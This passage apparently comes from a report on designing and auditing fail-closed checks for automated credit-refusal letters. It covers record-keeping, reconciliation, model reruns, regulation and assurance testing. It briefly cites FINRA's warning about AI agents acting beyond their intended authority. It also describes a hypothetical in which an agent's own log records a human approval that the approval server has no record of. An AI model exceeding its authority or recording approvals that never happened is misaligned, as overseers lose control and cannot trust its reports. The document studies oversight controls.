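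### When the decision and its record disagree

Even on the controlled path, releasing a letter and recording the release are separate steps, and the software can crash between them. If the gate mails first, a crash leaves a letter without a record, which looks exactly like a bypass. If it records first, a crash can leave a record of a letter it never mailed.

The gate can deal with this by logging each letter before and after sending it. It writes "about to send letter 4411", sends the letter, and then writes "sent". Goujon requires this order for AI agents and treats a failed write as a refusal, so nothing goes out when the log is full. After a crash, an "about to send" entry with no matching "sent" entry identifies a letter that somebody needs to look into, much like the unfinished tool calls in Guda and colleagues' pipeline.

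The gate must not simply try again, because the letter may already have been sent. The service built by Nandi and colleagues permanently claims each payment before sending it, so a retry can't send it twice, and later checks the outcome with the provider. In their tests, a client that kept retrying made 20 requests over eight cases but caused only eight payment attempts, and it never received the outcome of any of them. A client that had the service check with the provider resolved six of the eight cases, and the other two were still pending.

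If the decision and the record are in the same database, the lender can write both in one transaction, which the database either completes or undoes as a whole. This is the cleanest solution where it is possible, but a database can't undo a posted letter. The transaction could instead contain the refusal, the audit record and an instruction to mail the letter. The gate would then record that it was about to carry out the instruction before doing so. Two-phase commit covers separate systems. A coordinator checks whether each system is ready and lets them proceed only if all of them are. The mailing service would have to support this, and a print shop probably doesn't.

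The software can also undo a decision that it failed to complete and record. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* for a system that installs new software on a robot arm. The pipeline switches the robot to the new version for a trial period and records a promotion if the trial goes well. If the pipeline crashes during the trial, the robot is left running the new version with no promotion on record.

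Qin and colleagues call the trial a provisional state, meaning that the live system has changed but the record has no final result yet. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the switch, the software saves the old version's details and prepares a rollback step that can restore it.
2. Every provisional state has a deadline, by which the pipeline must either reach a final state or roll back.
3. If anything fails in the meantime, the software runs the rollback step and only then writes the final record.
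4. The record reads ROLLED_BACK if the rollback worked. If the rollback itself failed, the record reads FAILED, and a person has to sort out which version is running.

The method is called "audit-first" because the live system must return to the last state in the record. The final entry is still written last, so it describes what happened rather than what the software was about to do.

To test the method, the researchers injected failures at 12 points, 50 times each. They did the same with a fail-open version of the pipeline, which skipped the rollback and just wrote FAILED. That made 1,200 trials:

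| What failed | Record matched live system, audit-first | Record matched live system, fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the trial (4 points) | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| The rollback step (4 points) | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Writing the record (4 points) | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Total | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. Qin and colleagues themselves point out that the fail-open version's 400 mismatches follow from its definition, since it omits the step that would have restored agreement.

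The fail-open version ended all 600 trials with the new version running and FAILED in the record. The researchers counted this as a match only in the 200 trials in which the rollback would have failed anyway. The audit-first version matched in all 600 trials because its record was always accurate, even though the robot did not go back to the old software in those 200.

The audit-first version behaved as designed at all 12 points, and 95% of its trials finished within 335 milliseconds. As evidence that it behaved as designed, each set of 50 identical repeats counts as only one trial. The trials also covered only errors that the program could catch. If a power cut or forced shutdown stops the program between the rollback and the final record, someone has to compare the two by hand. Qin and colleagues suggest that a journal on disk could solve this problem.

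This system deploys software rather than deciding cases. Its method, audit-first rollback, is a poor fit for refusal letters, because nobody can roll back a posted letter and any correction is a new letter that needs its own audit. But the method would suit updates to the lender's scoring model and credit policy well, because every audit record names the versions used. If an update crashed halfway and left the new policy running under the old policy's number, thousands of audit records could name the wrong policy.

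### What one record should hold

For each letter, the lender could keep a record like this one:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Case identifier | R-4411 |
| Content fingerprint | Hash of the final print file |
| Data used | Hashes of the application and credit file as they stood that day |
| Step that caused the refusal | Minimum-score rule |
| Versions | Scoring model 8.2, credit policy 31, audit stage 5.4 |
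| Verdict | Pass |
| Reasons | The reasons in the letter and the factors behind the refusal |
| Reviewer or override | None (otherwise the name, authority, reason and expiry time) |
| Times | Audited 14:02:11, released 14:02:40, accepted by the mailing service 14:03:05 |
| Failed or missing audits | Timeout at 13:58:07 |

The last field is the easiest to leave out. If the software overwrites a timeout with the pass that followed, a letter that passed on its fifth attempt looks like one that passed on its first, and nobody can count the missing verdicts. An audit that never started leaves no record, so the gate has to record the missing audit when it holds the letter.

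Records of human reviews need as much detail. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) includes a sample record from a system that labels equipment faults. The software scored "faulty sensor" highest. The reviewer rejected one argument because it didn't apply to that serial number, added that replacing the sensor hadn't fixed the problem, and authorised the label "faulty linkage" instead. The record lists these three steps in order, with a reason for each and the scores before and after. A reader can work out what the reviewer contributed, which would be impossible if the record held only a name and "approved".

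The lender also has to consider who writes each field. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's own log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the server that issues approvals has no approval on file. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim. For another email, the agent's log lacks an identifier and the firm has lost an hour of the server's log. Zhao calls that case undecidable and has the auditor name the missing record. The lender should therefore take a reviewer's approval from the system in which she signed it, not from a field that the drafting agent filled in.

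A version number identifies a policy but doesn't contain its text, so the lender has to keep every policy it has used. Kaptein and colleagues also want the rules to give the same result for the same inputs. An auditor with the old rules and inputs can then recompute an enforcement decision.

How much detail a record needs depends on what the examiner has to establish. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) assesses, one property at a time, whether a reader can reconstruct a decision from its record. The lender can test this by giving an old record to a colleague who didn't work on the case. If she can't tell which rule caused the refusal, the record needs another field.

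### Matching letters to records

Five letters are enough to show how the nightly comparison uses these fields. The mailing service's list has five letters, and the audit log has five pass records, so the totals agree. Matching them by case identifier and fingerprint (shortened here to two characters) gives a different picture:

| Case | Fingerprint of mailed letter | Fingerprint in pass record | Finding |
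|---|---|---|---|
| R-1001 | a7 | a7 | Match |
| R-1002 | 3f | 3f and 3f | One letter, two records |
| R-1003 | c2 | c2 | Match |
| R-1004 | 58 | None | No record |
| R-1005 | e1 | 9b | The audit passed a different text |

The duplicate record for R-1002 hides the missing one for R-1004. In general, whenever the two totals are equal,

letters without a record = records without a letter + surplus duplicates.

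Equal totals therefore mean only that the errors on the two sides cancel out. Matching by case identifier exposes the problems with R-1002 and R-1004, but finding the one with R-1005 requires comparing fingerprints.

The fingerprints also suggest that the software probably wrote the same record for R-1002 twice, because both copies have the fingerprint 3f. If it had filed R-1004's pass under the wrong case, one of them would have the fingerprint 58. R-1004 is still unexplained. It may have bypassed the audit, or the lender may have lost its record. If the audit log is complete for that day, the letter disproves the claim that every letter passed. If an hour of the log is missing, the claim can't be decided until the lender finds other evidence, such as a signed receipt at the mailing service.

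Zhao recommends comparing mailed letters and audit records in both directions. A letter without a record may be a bypass. A record without a letter may belong to a letter that is still in the queue or one that will never reach the applicant. It could also describe an audit that never took place. Auditors call a false record of this kind a problem of occurrence, which ISA 315, an international auditing standard, treats separately from completeness. A hash chain can't help here because it can preserve a false record just as well as a true one.

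Timing causes false alarms. A letter that passes at 11:59 p.m. and reaches the mailing service at 12:01 a.m. appears on lists for two different days, so the lender should match across several days. The comparison software can also introduce errors. In an early version of the service built by Nandi and colleagues, one process read a payment as unfinished and then paused. Another process recorded the payment as complete, and the first then applied its outdated result. This happened six times, and each time the service reported a conflict and could not close its books. The researchers fixed it by locking the log while a process checks a payment's status with the provider and records the result.

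### Why running the model again is not enough

Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested how well a lender could make up for poor records by rerunning old applications and showing an examiner the results. The test used an ordinary statistical credit model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Han fitted the model to 5,808 past credit records, then refreshed it with more data, for a total of 7,745 records. The code and thresholds stayed the same, and the two versions were almost equally accurate overall on 1,937 other applications.

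The refreshed model nevertheless changed the decision on 23 of those applications. In case 2270, the old version estimated the risk at 0.5580 and denied the loan. The new one estimated 0.5488, just below the denial threshold of 0.55, and referred the case to a person. A lender that had kept only the new version couldn't reproduce the denial, and an explanation from the new model would describe a decision that the lender never made. At the same rate, a refresh would change the decision in about 119 of the invented lender's 10,000 daily cases.

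Models that run on another company's servers are harder to rerun, because the lender can't keep a copy. Han put 32 invented financial cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first in every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32 (90.6%). Claude Opus 5 also no longer accepts the setting that had let users reduce randomness in the answers. Within a single version, one answer in 960 differed, changing a clear credit approval to a referral. Han treats this as proof that answers can change within a version, not as an estimate of how often they do.

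A rerun that reproduces every decision is also weak evidence. With randomness turned off, one small model gave the same answers on 32 real credit applications in every run, but it approved all of them, including 12 that the original credit model had denied.

A more basic objection is that if the lender runs October's letter through the audit stage in March and it passes, the examiner learns that the letter was probably right, but not whether anyone checked it before it went out.

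Keeping the old model still usefully supplements the record. When Han went back to the preserved version, it denied case 2270 in all ten runs. Han also tested the stated reasons by changing three factors one at a time, and each change alone turned the denial into a referral. Han recommends that institutions keep the model along with its settings, the data its tools returned, the messages between agents and the thresholds. If a provider won't allow that, institutions can run a model on their own machines or give the AI less authority.

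### Keeping records without exposing applicants

Fuller records reveal more about applicants. A log with every credit file and every reason for refusal would be a tempting target for thieves, and many employees would have an excuse to look at it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an audit trail contains the data it is supposed to protect, and suggest storing the trail in two tiers.

The lender's first tier could hold the case identifier, fingerprints, versions, verdict, times and reviewer. These fields are enough to match every letter to a pass, and examiners and internal auditors could search them freely. The second tier would hold the letters, credit files and factors, and staff could open a case there only to investigate a complaint or a suspected error. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of events by default and allows single events to be disclosed, so an examiner could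 read one applicant's file without seeing the rest.

The first tier still links a case number to a refusal, so it is not anonymous. A letter's fingerprint can also reveal the reason for the refusal. The lender's letters follow a template, so someone who knew an applicant's name, address and letter date could write the letter with each possible reason, hash each version and see which one matched the fingerprint. The lender can prevent this by hashing each letter together with a long random number and keeping that number in the second tier.

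The lender can also keep the two tiers for different lengths of time, within legal retention periods. If it deletes an old letter and its random number, the hash chain remains valid because it contains only the fingerprint. The lender can still show that a letter in that case passed the audit, and when. But nobody can then check whether the verdict was right, so the lender should keep the contents for at least as long as an applicant can dispute the refusal.

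## What regulators and assurance standards require

The law determines how long the lender must keep its records and whether it must hold back an unaudited letter. Some rules on automated decisions require a check that stops a decision before it takes effect. Others require software to record events, firms to give reasons, or a named person to answer for the result. Very few mention failing closed, and a firm can comply with most of them while its pipeline fails open.

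### Rules that stop a decision

The clearest blocking rule for share orders is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers use their connection. Before then, some brokers had let customers send unchecked orders straight to the exchange.

The rule requires brokers to reject orders that exceed suitable price or size limits or that look like duplicates. Read literally, this only requires them to block an order when a check finds a problem, and a size check that has crashed hasn't found one. But for regulatory requirements that apply before an order is entered, such as those on short selling, brokers must prevent the order "unless there has been compliance". This wording is fail-closed, because a check that returns no result hasn't established compliance. The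 difference in wording may matter little in practice, since all the controls must be "reasonably designed", and a broker whose size check lets every order through when it crashes would struggle to show that it meets that standard.

Brokers must also keep most of these controls under their direct and exclusive control and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify compliance every year.

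Most other rules about audit failure concern the log rather than the verdict. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the control for audit logging failures from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. When logging fails, the organisation must alert people and take additional actions, but it decides whom to alert, how quickly, and which actions to take. It may shut the system down, but it may also overwrite the oldest records, stop recording, or do nothing more after the alert.

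Enhancement 4 of the same control is stricter and requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, when logging fails, unless another way of logging exists. None of NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, includes it. A high-impact system needs a warning when log storage runs low and a real-time alert when logging fails, but it doesn't have to stop. The catalogue also contains Anderson's 1972 reference monitor, almost unchanged, as control AC-25, but no baseline includes it.

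The US Department of Defense fills in some of NIST's blanks with configuration guides for particular products. ATO Pathways lists the titles of the rules on audit failure, and a dozen of them require operating systems, application servers and similar software to shut down by default "unless availability is an overriding concern". Many database products can comply either by shutting down by default or by letting an administrator choose that setting. Firewalls that lose contact with the central log server must queue their records locally, and intrusion detectors that run out of log space must keep running and overwrite the oldest records. Stopping an intrusion detector would leave the network unwatched.

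SQL Server must shut down on an audit failure unless availability is paramount, in which case it must keep processing. Microsoft's default is to continue, which is appropriate only when availability is paramount.

The lender could follow all these logging rules and still fail open, because the rules apply only when software can't write to the log. An audit stage that times out can still write "timeout" to a working log, and AU-5 doesn't then require the pipeline to hold the letter.

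### Rules that require a record

On this point, the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mainly requires record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Banks can keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

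None of these requirements makes release depend on an audit verdict. A pipeline that sent a letter whenever the audit timed out, and logged each case, would be keeping the kind of log that Article 12 is for. The Act comes closest to fail-closed design in Article 15, under which developers *may* make a system robust through measures such as "backup or fail-safe plans".

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for stand-alone high-risk uses, which include credit assessment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force six days before that date and postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028. According to the amendment, late technical standards and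 the slow creation of national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

Systems already in use when the high-risk duties take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A European lender that puts its credit model into service in November 2027 would have to comply only after such a change, while a competitor that launches the same model a month later would have to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage companies from adding an audit gate to an old system, if that counts as a significant design change and makes the whole system subject to the high-risk duties.

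An older American rule, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 21 CFR Part 11 from 1997, is more specific. It covers the electronic records that companies such as drug makers have to keep. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that preserve the earlier version of any changed record. It also requires a link between each electronic signature and its record, so that nobody can easily copy the signature to another record. The letter's hash provides this link in the lender's signed pass.

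Part 11 comes close to requiring a block where it requires software to enforce the permitted order of steps "as appropriate". A drug maker could apply this by having its software block the release of a batch until a quality reviewer has signed. The FDA has applied parts of the rule, including the one on audit trails, leniently since 2003, but the underlying record-keeping laws still apply in full.

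Retention periods vary widely:

| Rule | Minimum period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | 25 months after the lender notifies a consumer, 12 for most business credit | In force |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Three years after the decision | Starts January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| EU AI Act | Six months for logs | Starts December 2, 2027 for credit assessment |
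| 21 CFR Part 11 | As long as the record that the audit trail describes | In force |

Regulation B also requires the lender to keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, and a copy of the notice with its reasons. The lender therefore can't delete letters and credit files after a few months and keep only their fingerprints. If it has applicants in Colorado, it should plan to keep for three years whatever it needs to demonstrate compliance there.

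### Rules that require reasons

Regulation B requires the reasons stated in an adverse action letter to be specific and to be the principal reasons for the decision. This requirement applies to the letter, not the process behind it, so bypassing the audit is not itself a violation.

The audit can still affect whether a wrong letter is a violation. Under Regulation B, a faulty notice isn't a violation if it results from an "inadvertent error", which can include a computer malfunction. The lender has to show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors. It also has to correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. A working audit stage is good evidence of such procedures. A lender that deliberately designed its pipeline to send letters when the audit times out would have a much weaker defense, and one that knew about the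 resend tool and did nothing might have no defense.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) adds to what the letter must explain. It applies when software output materially influences a decision on matters such as lending, jobs or housing. Within 30 days of a refusal, the company must describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to ask for more information, including the software's version number. A lender can use its Regulation B letter if that letter also meets Colorado's requirements. The combined letter is due by the earlier of two deadlines, which are 30 days from the complete application under Regulation B and 30 days from the decision under the Colorado law.

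The draft rules of August 2026 went further. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), a company would not comply if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for the outcome. Such a rule comes close to blocking the decision, because a lender that can't find the true reason can't lawfully finish the process. It would have applied in the case of the Earnest employee who could not see why the model had declined an applicant.

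People can also ask for "meaningful human review" of a refusal, as far as is commercially reasonable. Colorado defines this term more fully than most laws do. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, be trained, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not default to that output. Under the final rules, a company that declines to offer a review because of cost or difficulty must support that position with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The review takes place only on request and after the refusal, so it doesn't stop the refusal from being issued.

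California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only if software substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To avoid being covered, a company needs a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. If the reviewer only signs off, the rules still apply, much as in Europe and the UK.

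Colorado adopted its final rules on November 19, 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, is challenging the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), it has 28 days from adoption, until about December 17, to request an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

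Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a fixable violation, but the attorney general can deny them that time if the violation was knowing or repeated. This gives a lender another reason to close a gap as soon as someone reports it.

### Rules that make someone accountable

Bank supervisors mostly let each bank choose its own mechanism and ask whether the bank manages the risk. On April 17, 2026, three US agencies replaced SR 11-7, their main text on model risk, which dated from 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), isn't enforceable, and failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although supervisors can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion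 in assets.

Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before its first use. If an urgent business need leads them to use it before validation, they should tell those affected about the model's limits and consider restrictions or closer monitoring. This exception resembles an override, but the guidance doesn't require a named person to sign for it. Internal auditors evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but they don't repeat the validation.

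The scope of SR 26-2 is a bigger problem for audit stages. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, as well as fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them. If the invented lender were a large bank, the guidance would cover its credit score but not the fixed rule that compares policy numbers, the language model that reads the letters or the gate that releases them. It would therefore cover almost none of the software that determines whether a letter can skip its audit.

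Bankers disagree about how to read the gap. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) describes it as leaving banks to sort out their own concerns, especially about agents. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology was moving too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still have to govern it. The guidance supports the second reading, since it tells banks to use their own risk management for anything it doesn't cover. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

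British guidance extends further into ordinary software. The PRA's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks approved to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects them to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, and to consider applying the same discipline to complex decision rules that aren't models but materially affect the business. Those could include an audit stage built entirely from fixed rules.

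Canada's equivalent, Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on May 1, 2027. It applies to insurers as well as banks, and it explicitly covers models that use machine learning. Institutions have to scale their controls to each model's risk.

FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns brokers about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and about chains of reasoning that are hard to audit. It suggests that firms decide where a person should be involved, track what agents do, and limit their actions. The report creates no new obligations, and tracking an agent's actions does not by itself enable a broker to stop them.

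### How an assurer tests the audit stage

When a rule leaves the method to the firm, somebody has to judge whether the method works. A lender can hire an independent accountant to report on it, which is called an assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of financial statements. ISAE 3402 covers companies that do processing for others, such as the lender's mailing service.

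The assurer separately assesses a control's design (whether it would achieve its purpose if it ran as intended) and its operating effectiveness (whether it ran that way throughout the period). Australia's cancellation system ran as its designers intended, but its design was deficient because the law had changed. Starling meant to screen customers against the whole sanctions list, which was a reasonable design, but a wrong setting made the control fail in operation. Under ISAE 3402, a Type 1 report covers the design on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers operation over a period. Only a Type 2 report would help with a claim about October's letters.

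Assurers usually test a control's operation by sampling. Suppose the assurer picks 59 of the lender's refusal letters at random and finds a valid pass for each. She can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of letters lack one, but 5% of the lender's 5,000 daily letters is 250. If ten letters a day go out unaudited, a sample of 59 has an 89% chance of containing none of them.

Like the lender's nightly comparison, her sample has to start from the mailing service's list. She also needs some evidence that this list is complete, and a Type 2 report on the mailing service would help. Once she has the list and the audit log, she may as well have software match every letter on the list to the log and use her sample to check that the matching works.

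### Why one test can be enough

Auditors often test an automated control once for each kind of case. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, explains in its standard AS 2201 that this is because entirely automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. Once auditors have established that such a control works, they can rely on it in later years without repeating the tests if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditors verify that the control hasn't changed. The PCAOB calls this benchmarking. It suits stable programs best, and auditors must periodically re-establish the baseline.

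The reasoning in the international standard ISA 330 is similar, but its definition of a change is broader. An automated control should keep working consistently unless somebody changes the program, including the tables, files and other permanent data it uses. Starling's sanctions list and the lender's credit policy are both data of this kind. Auditors must test an unchanged control at least once every three audits, and in the current period if it guards against a significant risk.

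Both standards concern financial statements, but the same reasoning applies to the lender's gate, which checks seven conditions. An assurer could test it with one letter that meets all seven and seven more that each fail a different one. If the gate releases the first letter and holds the others, the results are good evidence of how it will treat every other letter, because the same few lines of code handle them all. She would then spend most of her time checking who can change the code, the keys and the policy number.

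**A single test is weaker evidence when the audit stage is itself a model.** A fixed rule treats the same kind of error the same way every time, so one test is enough. A language model that checks letters for misleading reasons might miss one in ten. It would still pass a single test 90% of the time, so one pass proves little. If the model catches 29 planted errors out of 29, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of errors like those.

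A vendor can also update a model without the change appearing in the lender's change records, because the lender may call the model by the same name all year. Han found in tests that decisions can differ between releases. Four updates in a year would give the lender five versions to test, and 29 tests for each would make 145. The lender can reduce this work if the vendor agrees in the contract to keep the version fixed. The lender should also treat prompts and thresholds as part of the program, since editing a prompt can alter the check as much as new code would.

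AS 2201 doesn't forbid auditors from benchmarking a model of this sort, but the standard's conditions are hard to meet. A version that the lender runs on its own machines, set to give the same output each time, comes closest to meeting them. Even then, it could be consistently wrong, like the small model in Han's study that approved every application.

None of this applies when a person does the audit. The assurer then has to sample reviews across the period and across reviewers, and she would learn more from the lender's results on seeded letters than from the signatures.

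### What a report could say about the lender

Suppose the lender closes its resend route in September, runs the nightly comparison from October to December, and keeps all its records. An assurer could conclude that, in all material respects, the lender's controls over the release of refusal letters were suitably designed and operated effectively during those three months. That conclusion would give *reasonable* assurance, which is high but not absolute. For a *limited* assurance report, the assurer does less work and usually concludes only that nothing came to its attention suggesting a problem.

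If the lender claims that no letter went out without a pass, one stray letter disproves the claim. Companies therefore tend to claim only that their controls give reasonable assurance of this, which one stray letter doesn't necessarily disprove. The assurer then has to judge how much a failure matters, and the cause can matter more than the number of letters. Ten letters lost in one crash, which the lender found the next morning, may not change her conclusion, but ten from a tool nobody had listed probably should, because they show that the lender didn't control every route.

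An assurance report can't guarantee that every letter was right, because the engagement covers the check and not the credit decisions. It also can't guarantee that nobody got around the check, since employees can work together to defeat a control. It doesn't cover later periods either, and these reports usually state that controls may later become inadequate or fail. If the reporting period ends in December and the lender switches vendors on January 1, the report describes a pipeline the lender no longer runs.

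### Whether the rules should require it

One could argue that regulators should require mandatory checks to fail closed. The lender chooses how its pipeline behaves, but the applicant suffers if it chooses badly. Leaving the choice open also produces rules such as AU-5, which an organisation can satisfy by sending an alert and carrying on. An examiner can test compliance with a fail-closed rule in minutes by switching off the audit stage, whereas a firm's judgement about risk is much harder to examine. The market access rule has long required brokers to stop non-compliant orders in some of the world's fastest markets.

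The argument for letting firms decide whether to fail closed is that delaying a hospital referral does more harm than delaying a refusal letter, so a single rule for every case would get some wrong. Companies also complain about cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) told Colorado on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of its draft were operationally infeasible, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed the state for stronger rules. Neither side was discussing failing closed, but a requirement to do so would raise much the same disagreement.

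Crenshaw also objected to Colorado's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", because it gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against". That is a fair argument against discretion. A firm that wants to use its own judgement must also accept a regulator's judgement afterwards. With a plain rule about missing verdicts, it would at least know what to build.

The Department of Defense's wording seems the best starting point, because it makes stopping the default and requires whoever wants an exception to justify it. A financial regulator could require firms to hold any decision without an audit verdict unless they have recorded, before the failure, why a delay would do more harm than an unaudited release. The hospital could meet that test for an urgent referral, but the lender couldn't for a letter with a 30-day deadline. Firms can start claiming routinely that "availability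 is an overriding concern", so somebody outside the team that runs the pipeline would have to approve each exception.

A rule that requires mandatory checks to fail closed also has to specify which decisions need a check. The lender's audit is mandatory only because its management made it so. If the law required only that mandatory checks fail closed, the lender could comply by making the audit optional, and applicants would be worse off. The market access rule avoids this problem by specifying which checks brokers must have and requiring those checks to stop orders.
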